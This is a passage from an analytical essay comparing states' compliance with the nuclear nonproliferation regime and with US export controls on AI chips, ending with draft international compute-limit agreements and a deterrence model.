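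As far as anyone knows, breaches have not become more common since 2008, which suggests that this loss of coherence did not weaken the ban itself. The IAEA Board's only findings of noncompliance since the exemption, against Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025, concerned programmes that had begun before it. Nobody has found a member that started a secret weapons programme after 2008.

Secret programmes can take a long time to discover, as Syria's hidden fuel rods did. Inspections and sanctions also became tougher in these years and could have offset some of the damage. The record is therefore good evidence against a large, quick effect on the ban and weaker evidence against a small or slow one.

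The clearest damage came from Pakistan, which, like India, is outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. Pakistan asked for the same exemption as India and, when it did not get it, blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. It could do so because the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva works by consensus. Its delegate called the Indian exemption "discriminatory", but also said it would widen the gap between the two countries' stocks of weapons material, so Pakistan would have had a military reason to object even if it had thought the exemption fair.

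The exception has not yet become a general rule. According to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026), members of the suppliers' group still could not agree in 2025 on whether to let India join. China objects that the group has never admitted a state outside the NPT, and has reportedly argued that if India gets in, Pakistan should too. According to a United Nations record of a 2024 meeting on the treaty, a group of treaty members reaffirmed the old rule that suppliers should require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activity. These members also objected to turning voluntary inspection measures into legal duties.

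### Who refuses the Additional Protocol

The most important of those voluntary measures is the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with the protocol in force in June 2025, 138 of which also had comprehensive safeguards. A year later 140 states had both, according to a statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (*IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)*). At the end of 2024 another 47 states had comprehensive safeguards without the protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (*The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*).

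Newcomers, such as Timor-Leste, Guinea and Somalia, have little or no nuclear activity. The list of important holdouts has hardly changed. *Durable institution under fire?* (Gibbons and Herzog, 2022) listed Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela.

These refusals limit what the IAEA can know. In a country with both agreements, the agency may eventually conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, as it did for 75 countries for 2024. Without the protocol, it can draw that conclusion only about the material a government has declared. Gibbons and Herzog add that nobody has ever caught a state cheating while it had the protocol in force. This is partly a selection effect, because a government with a secret programme has good reason to refuse the protocol.

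Several holdouts give fairness as their reason. In 2023 Brazil said that tightening inspections would worsen an "already profound imbalance" between disarmament and nonproliferation. Egypt said that tying the protocol to the treaty's obligations would upset the original bargain, and Iran rejected any new duties while the five fail to disarm. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2024) quotes all three. In 2025 Brazil cited a document from the 2010 review conference saying that the protocol should apply universally once nuclear weapons have been eliminated.

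But other governments with similar complaints have accepted the protocol. Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, six countries that press the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The other four members, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, all have the protocol in force. Two-thirds of this very critical group have accepted it, compared with about three-quarters of all states without nuclear weapons, a difference that means little in a group of six.

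The table compares some of the critics and gives reasons other than fairness that might explain what each did. Those reasons are inferred from each country's circumstances.

| Country | Additional Protocol in force | Complaint | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | New duties would worsen the imbalance | Wants to protect its enrichment technology and its work on a nuclear-powered submarine |
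| Egypt | No | New duties would upset the original bargain | Fears Israel's arsenal; has a record of undeclared experiments |
| Iran | No, though it applied it for two periods | The five have not disarmed | Had undeclared sites and material |
| Indonesia | Since 1999 | Inspection rules should not exempt any nuclear material | Wanted foreign nuclear technology |
| South Africa | Since 2002 | The protocol should stay voluntary | Wanted to prove it had given up its weapons |
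| Mexico | Since 2011 | The five should do more to disarm | Has little sensitive technology to protect |

A country's nuclear interests seem to predict whether it accepts the additional protocol better than its complaints do. Similar interests shaped Indonesia's decision on the NPT itself. It showed little interest in the treaty for most of the 1970s, then decided to ratify when it wanted reactors and American export rules made them hard for non-members to buy. In 1978 its technology minister told parliament that joining would also help in foreign aid talks. For the smallest holdouts, a shortage of staff may be a better explanation than concerns about fairness or a desire for secrecy. Of 45 states without an additional protocol that the IAEA assessed for 2024, 14 still had the old version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most reporting.

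Among the holdouts, Egypt is the strongest evidence that perceived unfairness matters. In 1995 Arab states agreed not to force a vote on making the NPT permanent only because the conference also called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which would have bound Israel. In 2010 members promised to hold a conference on this in 2012, but it didn't take place. Egypt's delegation walked out of a treaty meeting in 2013, and its ambassador complained that other countries expected Egypt to honour its concessions without delivering their side of the deal. Egypt was objecting to a broken promise as well as to an unequal treaty. But the promise concerned a neighbour's nuclear weapons, so Egypt had a security interest in it too.

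States that refuse the Additional Protocol have also lost fairly little. Russia has financed reactors in Egypt and Belarus, although neither country has the protocol in force. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it also accepted regional inspection arrangements as an interim substitute. Brazil and Argentina already had such an arrangement, under which they inspect each other's plants.

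### Opposing a duty that costs nothing

South Africa provides better evidence for the legitimacy view than the holdouts do. In 2025 it sided with Brazil and Egypt in saying that the protocol should stay voluntary. South Africa has had the protocol since 2002, so a compulsory protocol would bring it no new inspections, and it can't have been trying to keep inspectors out. It may have objected on principle, or it may have wanted to please other developing countries without giving anything up.

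Resentment may also have weakened support for proposals to make it harder to leave the NPT. After North Korea withdrew, the United States wanted to stop other members from acquiring nuclear technology under the treaty and then leaving with it. A government with no plans to leave would lose almost nothing under such a rule, but when American officials proposed it in 2010, it made little progress. Tannenwald says resentment made states without nuclear weapons reluctant to accept stronger withdrawal rules. Gibbons and Herzog point instead to Russia and China, which did not champion the proposal and had closer ties with North Korea. Both explanations could be right, since a resentful majority would make it easier for two great powers to let the proposal fail.

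The largest effect of these complaints may be that the protocol remains optional for all states. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, opposes making it compulsory, although many of its members have accepted it. The IAEA's member governments therefore still call joining a sovereign decision and can only encourage the remaining states to do so. Russia also insists that the protocol is voluntary, so resentment among weaker states is not the only obstacle.

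### Promises not to enrich uranium

The NPT does not forbid enrichment plants, which can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The United States has still tried to persuade countries to give up these plants. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or separate plutonium on its territory, and advocates of nonproliferation called this the "gold standard" for future deals.

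To states without the technology, the countries that already had it seemed to be trying to keep others from getting it. Among later American nuclear agreements, only the one with Taiwan contains the same promise. Saudi Arabia would not accept it, and its 2025 agreement with the United States does not cover enrichment. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA denounced even a reactor fuel bank, which was meant to make national plants unnecessary, as "nuclear apartheid".

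The complaint also comes from an American ally, South Korea. It has adopted the Additional Protocol and depends on American troops, but it resented being barred from enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel when the United States let Japan do both. The newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". South Korea also had a commercial reason to object, because it wanted to become a global nuclear supplier. In October 2025 the United States told South Korea that it supported peaceful enrichment and reprocessing there. The comparison with Japan probably helped South Korea in the negotiations, but it is hard to tell whether it mattered as much as the money or the alliance.

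### Sanctions on North Korea

A third country that applies sanctions has to inspect cargo, monitor its banks and turn away some trade, mostly for the sake of other countries' security. Coe and Vaynman thought the great powers had the resources to coerce only a few countries. Coercion takes more resources if third countries don't enforce the sanctions.

The UN sanctions on North Korea bind every UN member. The Security Council also asks each government to report what it has done to enforce them, but many have reported late or never. Whether a country has filed a report doesn't prove whether it still trades with North Korea. Many small countries lack officials who know how to write these reports, so the managerial view explains missing reports at least as well as resentment does.

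Enforcement of sanctions on North Korea has been uneven from the start. Gibbons and Herzog quote a study of the first sanctions, adopted in 2006, which found that "little was done to enforce the measures". They also report that Russia and China have sometimes resisted strong sanctions and sometimes failed to fully apply those they had voted for. China's trade with North Korea matters far more than that of most other countries combined, so how much the sanctions hurt depends largely on what China does.

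A UN panel of experts used to investigate violations and publish its findings. It stopped work in spring 2024 after Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. The United States and ten partners, including Japan, South Korea and several European countries, set up their own monitoring team. Its first report, in May 2025, described arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, supplies of oil products, and the use of North Korean workers.

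Russia's veto ended a UN panel that had been gathering evidence about Russia's own trade with North Korea. Concern about fairness to countries without nuclear weapons poorly explains the veto, especially as Russia is one of the five countries the NPT favours. But the veto may make resentment more damaging, because a government that distrusts the United States can more easily dismiss a report by American partners than one by a UN panel, even if both contain the same facts.

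### The sanctions restored on Iran

The dispute over Iran in 2025 went further, because the great powers no longer agreed on whether the UN sanctions existed. The Security Council had lifted earlier sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, with an arrangement known as *snapback* for bringing them back:

1. A party to the deal could tell the Council that Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments.
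2. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.
3. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, including those of Russia, China and Pakistan, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal until April 2026 failed by the same margin.

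Russia argued that the European countries could not use the snapback clause after failing to meet their own obligations under the Iran nuclear deal. In October, Russia, China and Iran told the UN that the snapback had no legal force and that the resolution behind the deal had expired on schedule. The following month, the United States told the IAEA's Board that the old resolutions were "back in effect" (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

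Russia's argument rests on the principle, recognised in many legal systems, that a party which breaks a bargain shouldn't profit from the other side's breach. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran had reason to feel cheated. But Russia and China also had practical reasons to side with Iran, since China buys Iranian oil and Iran had supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine.

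The vote is a rough test of whether other governments shared the objection. Of the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognises, only Russia and China supported continued relief. Of the Council's ten elected members, six voted against it, none of which had nuclear weapons, while two abstained and two, including Pakistan, voted in favour. On this occasion, most of the elected members did not treat the unfairness of the nuclear order as a reason to protect Iran. Some may have wanted to please the United States, however, and a Council vote is weak evidence of what a country's customs officers do afterwards.

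Countries that would prefer to keep trading with Iran can now justify this by saying that they are following the law as two permanent members of the Security Council understand it. They can do so without defending Iran's conduct or announcing that they are breaking sanctions. The United States may still threaten their banks, but it will be enforcing its own wishes, which these governments have a respectable legal argument for ignoring.

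### Cheap talk or cheap refusal

An enforcement theorist can accept almost all of this and still deny that fairness matters. Governments have complained about the treaty since before it came into force, and the ban has held. On this view, governments lose nothing by complaining and would pursue the same interests if they didn't. Tannenwald reports that some conservative critics call the complaints a "cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous technology. In New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots*, the American lawyer and former official Christopher Ford remarked on how often people argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms, which he thought historically unusual for disputes between countries that have a technology and countries that want it.

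Tannenwald replied that many of the governments making these complaints are not seeking nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to the charge that they want an excuse to build a bomb, but a weaker one to the suspicion that they want an excuse for something smaller, such as keeping inspectors away from a profitable plant.

The better reply in defense of the legitimacy view is that resentment should affect compliance where a government loses little by refusing. Suppose a government would give up 2 units of other benefits to avoid doing something it thinks is unfair. If building a bomb would leave it 50 units worse off, resentment won't lead it to build one. If accepting the Additional Protocol would leave it only 1 unit better off, resentment is enough to make it refuse. If it would lose nothing by ignoring a request for a sanctions report, even a slight grievance is enough for it to do so.

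This fits the pattern fairly well, since the ban has held while support for new duties and enforcement has been patchy. But any other small reason would produce the same pattern. A trade deal worth 2 units or an overworked ministry would also lead the government to refuse the protocol and ignore the report without changing its decision about the bomb. The legitimacy reply explains why a real effect would be hard to see, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

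### Whether the members are drifting apart

Predictions that the treaty will unravel often assume that the gap between the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and everyone else is growing. Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested this assumption on the statements countries make at the treaty's review conferences. They used Wordfish, a method political scientists often apply to party manifestos. Analysts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) have since used it on speeches about the newer treaty banning all nuclear weapons.

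Wordfish places speakers on a line according to how often they use different words. In its standard form, it assumes that

expected uses of a word = exp(a + b + w × x)

Here a allows for how much the speaker says, b for how common the word is, w for how strongly the word separates the speakers, and x for the speaker's position on the line. If "disarmament" had a w of 0.5, a country at +1 would use it about 2.7 times as often as a country at −1 in a statement of the same length. The computer estimates all four values together from the word counts. Researchers then have to decide what the line represents, and Barnum and Lo interpreted theirs as running from an emphasis on nonproliferation to an emphasis on disarmament.

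They found little evidence that the five and the other members were moving apart. This counts against the idea that resentment has grown steadily, and against Tannenwald's impression that talk of double standards had become more pronounced since the Cold War. But a wide gap can do harm even if it isn't growing. The article also came out before the 2022 and 2026 conferences, so it doesn't cover the most recent disputes. And a country might repeat the same speech for decades while becoming less willing to search ships.

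Gibbons and Herzog are more worried. They argue that the NPT has lasted because of its wide membership, ability to adapt, enforcement and fairness, and that the rise of China and the recovery of Russia endanger all of these. They consider unfairness the most serious threat, because great-power rivalry makes disarmament less likely and makes a divided membership less willing to help. They allow that a world with several great powers might give smaller states more of a say.

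Their own examples suggest a different ranking. Russia sold reactors to countries that refused the protocol, and Russia and China applied sanctions weakly and showed no enthusiasm for tighter withdrawal rules. These are failures of cooperation among the countries that benefit from the treaty's inequality, as is the American withdrawal from the Iran deal. Resentment among the other members may have made each failure easier, but it didn't cause them.

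The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not settle on wording about Iran, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Afterwards, the New Agenda Coalition said that many states without nuclear weapons had been flexible in the negotiations and that it had expected more flexibility from the five. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a modest text on improving the review process.

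Some states may also be withdrawing more quietly. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* describes smaller delegations and less senior speakers than usual, with only four countries sending a minister to give their opening statement. Staying away takes less effort than almost any other form of refusal. But small foreign ministries have few diplomats to spare, and most people expected little from the meeting, so low attendance could reflect a sensible use of time.

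### How to separate resentment from interest

Researchers could test the cheap-talk view with the review conference statements that Barnum and Lo studied. Governments were making these statements for more than twenty years before the Additional Protocol existed, so nobody could have written the early complaints about unfairness as an excuse for refusing it. Researchers could score each country's early statements for such complaints, then check whether the countries that complained most accepted the protocol later than others or not at all. They would need to compare countries with similar nuclear industries, enemies and dependence on the United States. If the early complaints made no difference among such countries, the cheap-talk view would look much stronger.

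Progress on disarmament around 2010 was a chance to see whether a fairer regime would win more cooperation. President Obama had promised to seek a world without nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia had agreed to cut their arsenals. Mexico brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force in 2011, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt did not. This is only mild evidence against the legitimacy view, because the United States also planned to spend heavily on modernising its weapons, which gave sceptics good reason to doubt that much had changed.

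A cleaner experiment would be for the five nuclear-weapon states to accept the same inspections on all their civilian plants that they ask of others. That would make the rules fairer without changing what inspectors could see in Brazil or Egypt. If the two countries then accepted the Additional Protocol, unfairness had probably been a real obstacle. If they still refused, but accepted it once Russia and other suppliers made it a condition of selling reactors, their decision depended on the consequences of refusing.

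## How governments and firms have complied with controls on AI chips

No treaty limits AI chips, so the closest evidence on compliance with a compute agreement is how governments and companies have treated American export controls. The United States wrote these controls mostly on its own, to protect its security and keep advanced chips from China. China never agreed to obey them, and selling smuggled chips is legal there, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research institute Epoch AI. Companies comply by following American law, which the United States says covers American chips even after they leave the country. Other governments, which have signed no agreement, comply by helping the United States enforce that law.

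### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It identified these chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly, which kept them outside the rule. BIS restricted them too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. These sales were lawful but did little to serve the rule's purpose, just as whalers could have fully obeyed their quotas without saving the whales.

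In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

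Policy on sales to China changed even faster. The United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. By March 2026 Nvidia was starting to make the H200, a much more powerful chip, for customers in China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia,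 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. And it threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter controls.

### How many chips reached China anyway

The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. An enforcement theorist would expect this, because the 2023 rule removed the best legal substitutes, which raised the gain from smuggling. But demand for AI chips was also growing very quickly in those months, so the rule may not explain all of the increase.

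The published estimates differ in what they count. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one H100-equivalent.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

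The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) relied on press reports and on Chinese online marketplaces, where its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips. They called the sellers' stock figures patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS figure forward.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it started with chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted in 2024 and 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, partly using CNAS's method. So the three published estimates agree partly because they share data and assumptions.

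Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI estimated at 10 to 80 percent, with 25 percent as its middle guess. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 if 80 percent was discovered and 2 million if only 10 percent was. Two cases, neither proved in court, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged chips. In one, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

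Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, so a gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, but this gap is large and appears where prosecutors say the chips went.

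Epoch AI's central estimate would equal about a third of China's AI computing power. Even at the low end, the controls failed to stop a lot of smuggling. They probably still had some effect, since Chinese buyers would hardly pay smugglers' prices if they could easily get the same chips legally.

### Prosecutions and the officials behind them

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In October the FBI and other agencies announced the arrest of a California company owner over more than $300 million of servers. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles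 Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If the allegations are true, the accused in both cases knew the rule they were breaking.

Total penalties for export control violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress*. But these figures cover every kind of export BIS controls, and the 65 convictions in 2025 include cases about guns and aircraft parts. Two of the largest recent fines, $252 million for Applied Materials and $95 million for Cadence, were for chipmaking equipment and design software.

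The deterrence condition from the enforcement view gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $100 million of servers could gain a smuggler $50 million to $100 million before costs. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty must be worth at least $200 million to $400 million to deter the smuggler. That is about as much as BIS collected for all violations in 2025. Prison adds a lot to the penalty for an American executive, who could face up to 20 years, but very little for a broker who stays in China. The chance of punishment is also lower than the chance of exposure, because smuggling can be reported in the news without anyone being convicted.

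Kessler (2026), who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, and asked for $301 million and 669 positions. He also wanted to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. A year earlier, BIS had only 12 officers checking exports abroad, according to Axios (2025). Kessler had reason to stress the shortage because he was asking for money, but BIS's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, which is a heavy load for investigations that cross several borders. The unit's budget is about one-twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. For 2026, BIS as a whole asked for $303 million and Congress gave it $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

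### Malaysia and Singapore

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Later that year Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) says Malaysia did so under American pressure. The reference to American origin supports this account, because a government worried about the chips themselves would have little reason to mention where they came from. This is weak evidence, though, since nearly all the chips that matter have American designs.

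Malaysia has enforced the permit rule to some extent. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October, both falsely declared as ordinary components. They linked the shipments to a group behind at least five smuggling attempts, with more than $25 million of goods seized, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The value of those goods is less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade figures for the previous two years.

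Limited capacity could explain much of the shortfall, because a customs officer who sees a crate of "electric components" doesn't know who bought what from Nvidia. In November 2026, after a rack of 72 restricted chips that had gone to a Malaysian buyer turned up in Shanghai, Malaysia asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian customers. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government also admitted it had no specific law against physically re-exporting the chips. That admission seems to conflict with the permit rule, which suggests the rule has gaps or officials disagree about what it covers.

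But Malaysia also earns money from data centres and trade, and has no obvious quarrel with Chinese customers. In November, less than two weeks after the United States had threatened countries that tolerate evasion, Malaysian ministers said their country would cooperate with American rules. The government also told data centre operators to follow the new American rule. In their reported statements, the ministers didn't say whether they agreed that China should go without the chips.

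Singapore introduced its own controls, and some business moved to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company that rented Malaysian computing power through a Singapore subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its rules, the Malaysian supplier asked the company to register in Malaysia instead. Stricter enforcement in one country can therefore look successful there while changing little overall. Each intermediary also has a reason to wait for the others, since the first to act loses business.

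### The Gulf states

The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf states in 2023. In 2025 it made agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that let them invest in American chips if they met security conditions. The November 2026 rule keeps a licence requirement for the Emirates but exempts deals among approved companies, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight.

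Hurd distinguishes coercion from self-interest as reasons to comply. Malaysia could buy chips without a licence, and American pressure threatened to take that freedom away, which fits coercion. The Gulf states already needed licences and gained easier access by accepting conditions, so their cooperation looks more like self-interest. But the United States had created the restriction it offered to ease, and it could tighten the terms again, so coercion and self-interest are hard to separate when one supplier controls something that everyone wants.

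### Allied suppliers

The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan matter because they make things that China can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, Japanese companies make other essential equipment, and Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

The Netherlands and Japan introduced licence rules for chipmaking equipment in 2023, after talks with the United States, but they haven't gone as far as the United States wants. In its annual report, BIS acknowledges a continuing "lack of alignment" with partners and allies, and calls chipmaking equipment a particular concern. These governments have capable officials, so weak capacity is unlikely to explain the gap. They may be less worried about China than the United States is, or they may want to protect their companies' sales. The United States has also used trade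 negotiations to get other countries to match its controls, which suggests it didn't expect shared concern to be enough.

Taiwan has gone further in prosecuting people. Its authorities indicted nine in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Taiwan depends on American protection, so Miller's theory of sanctions would predict its cooperation. It also has its own reason to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army, which might one day attack it. Both motives favor cooperation, so we can't tell from Taiwan's conduct which matters more.

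### Ambiguity, capacity and consent

Enforcement theory fits the smugglers best, because they hide what they ship and have a lot to gain. Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first when the United States lifted its H20 restriction, which is what one would expect if buyers were comparing prices and risks.

The managerial view does better on rented computing power. In October 2023 BIS barred companies from exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't expressly say whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and rented out time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Companies could reasonably conclude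 that renting was legal. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited it all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence. If most of them apply or stop, that would support the managerial claim that companies follow a rule once they understand it, though they may also be responding to BIS's threat to cut off those that do neither. The ambiguity may have suited some of these companies, as Downs would suspect, but they didn't write the rule, and BIS could have clarified it at any time in three years.

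The evidence separates the explanations much less clearly for intermediary governments. A government would seize a few shipments and miss most of the rest whether its customs service lacked staff or information, it expected no penalty for doing little, or it thought the rule wasn't its responsibility. The legitimacy view is plausible because these countries had no say in the rules, and the licence exemption for American companies in the five listed countries treats local competitors worse. But there is little direct evidence that resentment changed what any customs service did.

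A sharp fall in smuggling through Malaysia after the November rule would not clearly show that willingness had been the main problem. The rule raises the penalty for states that look away without giving their customs officers any new equipment, but it also reduces the number of chips that enter Malaysia. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so smuggling could fall because there are fewer chips to smuggle. A better measure would be the share of imported chips that inspectors can still find in the country a year later. An even more informative test would be to give one of these governments Nvidia's sales records, which take little effort to share, and see whether its seizures rise without any new threat.

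### The cost of American reversals

Some reversals changed behaviour even when the rule never took effect. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent in a year, and Tom's Hardware attributed part of the rush to buyers stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start. Malaysia was building many data centres anyway, so some of these orders would have come without the rule. Governments and companies that had protested against the rule also saw their protests succeed.

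In a later reversal, BIS published a rule extending its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies and then paused it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The firm also noted the growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy. BIS's annual report still lists the H20 restriction among its achievements for 2025, although the government lifted it after three months.

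Frequent rule changes weaken a threat because the target may expect to outlast it. If a penalty would cost a company $10 million but there is an even chance that the government will drop the rule first, the expected cost is only $5 million. This applies less to smugglers, because changing a rule doesn't excuse old violations. The California charges, for example, mainly concern shipments from 2023 and 2024, before the later relaxations. Frequent changes probably do more to weaken threats against governments, because those threats depend on what a future administration will want.

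Reversals also make the rules less coherent in Franck's sense. It is hard to persuade Malaysia that a server is too dangerous to let through to China while Nvidia prepares to sell H200s to Chinese buyers. The United States can reply that it knows the buyer and chooses the chip in a licensed sale, whereas a smuggler may supply newer models to anyone. That distinction is reasonable, but it implies that the United States aims to control what China gets and on what terms, and other governments may see that aim as serving American commercial interests as much as security.

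The weakest part of American policy may be what it offers in return for cooperation. Malaysia introduced permits at American request and seized smuggled servers, and Singapore tightened its controls, but the United States put both on its list of high-risk countries in November 2026. The listing had a basis, since the diversion was real, but it invites the same complaint as the nuclear sanctions that stayed in place after countries had limited their programmes. The summary of the rule lists several punishments for countries that tolerate evasion but mentions no reward for those that stop it.

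## Which mechanism an AI compute agreement could rely on

Under a compute agreement, governments would limit what they do with their own chips and let their rivals check that they comply, whereas American export controls are meant to keep chips from another country. Governments haven't negotiated such an agreement, so the best guide to what it would require is a handful of drafts by researchers.

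### What the drafts would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears AI much more capable than people could wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its members would have four main duties concerning chips:

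1. Report clusters. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each government submits a register within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days.
2. Admit inspectors. At first, inspectors have continuous physical access to the declared chips.
3. Limit training runs. Members ban runs that use more than 10^24 operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
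4. Control resale. Members give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. They can normally sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the agreement.

The ban would cover models of a size that companies have already built, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Members could keep using their existing models, though. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which is probably harder to check than anything involving chips.

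Drafters would prefer to ban dangerous AI itself, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that such a ban isn't workable yet because people understand the dangers too poorly. The substitute is to limit operations such as large training runs, which inspectors can at least look for.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Seven call for on-site inspectors, but only three include export controls on AI chips. Four would ban training runs above a set number of operations, which is 10^24 in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Most countries would give up nothing under a limit of 10^27, but a limit of 10^24 would affect many universities and medium-sized companies.

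### Punishment that comes too late

The deterrence condition from the enforcement view assumed that others catch a cheat after one period. Suppose instead that a state gains G in each of m periods before anyone catches it, and then loses L in every later period. Complying pays when

G × (1 + δ + … + δ^(m−1)) ≤ L × (δ^m + δ^(m+1) + …)

which simplifies to

G ≤ L × δ^m / (1 − δ^m)

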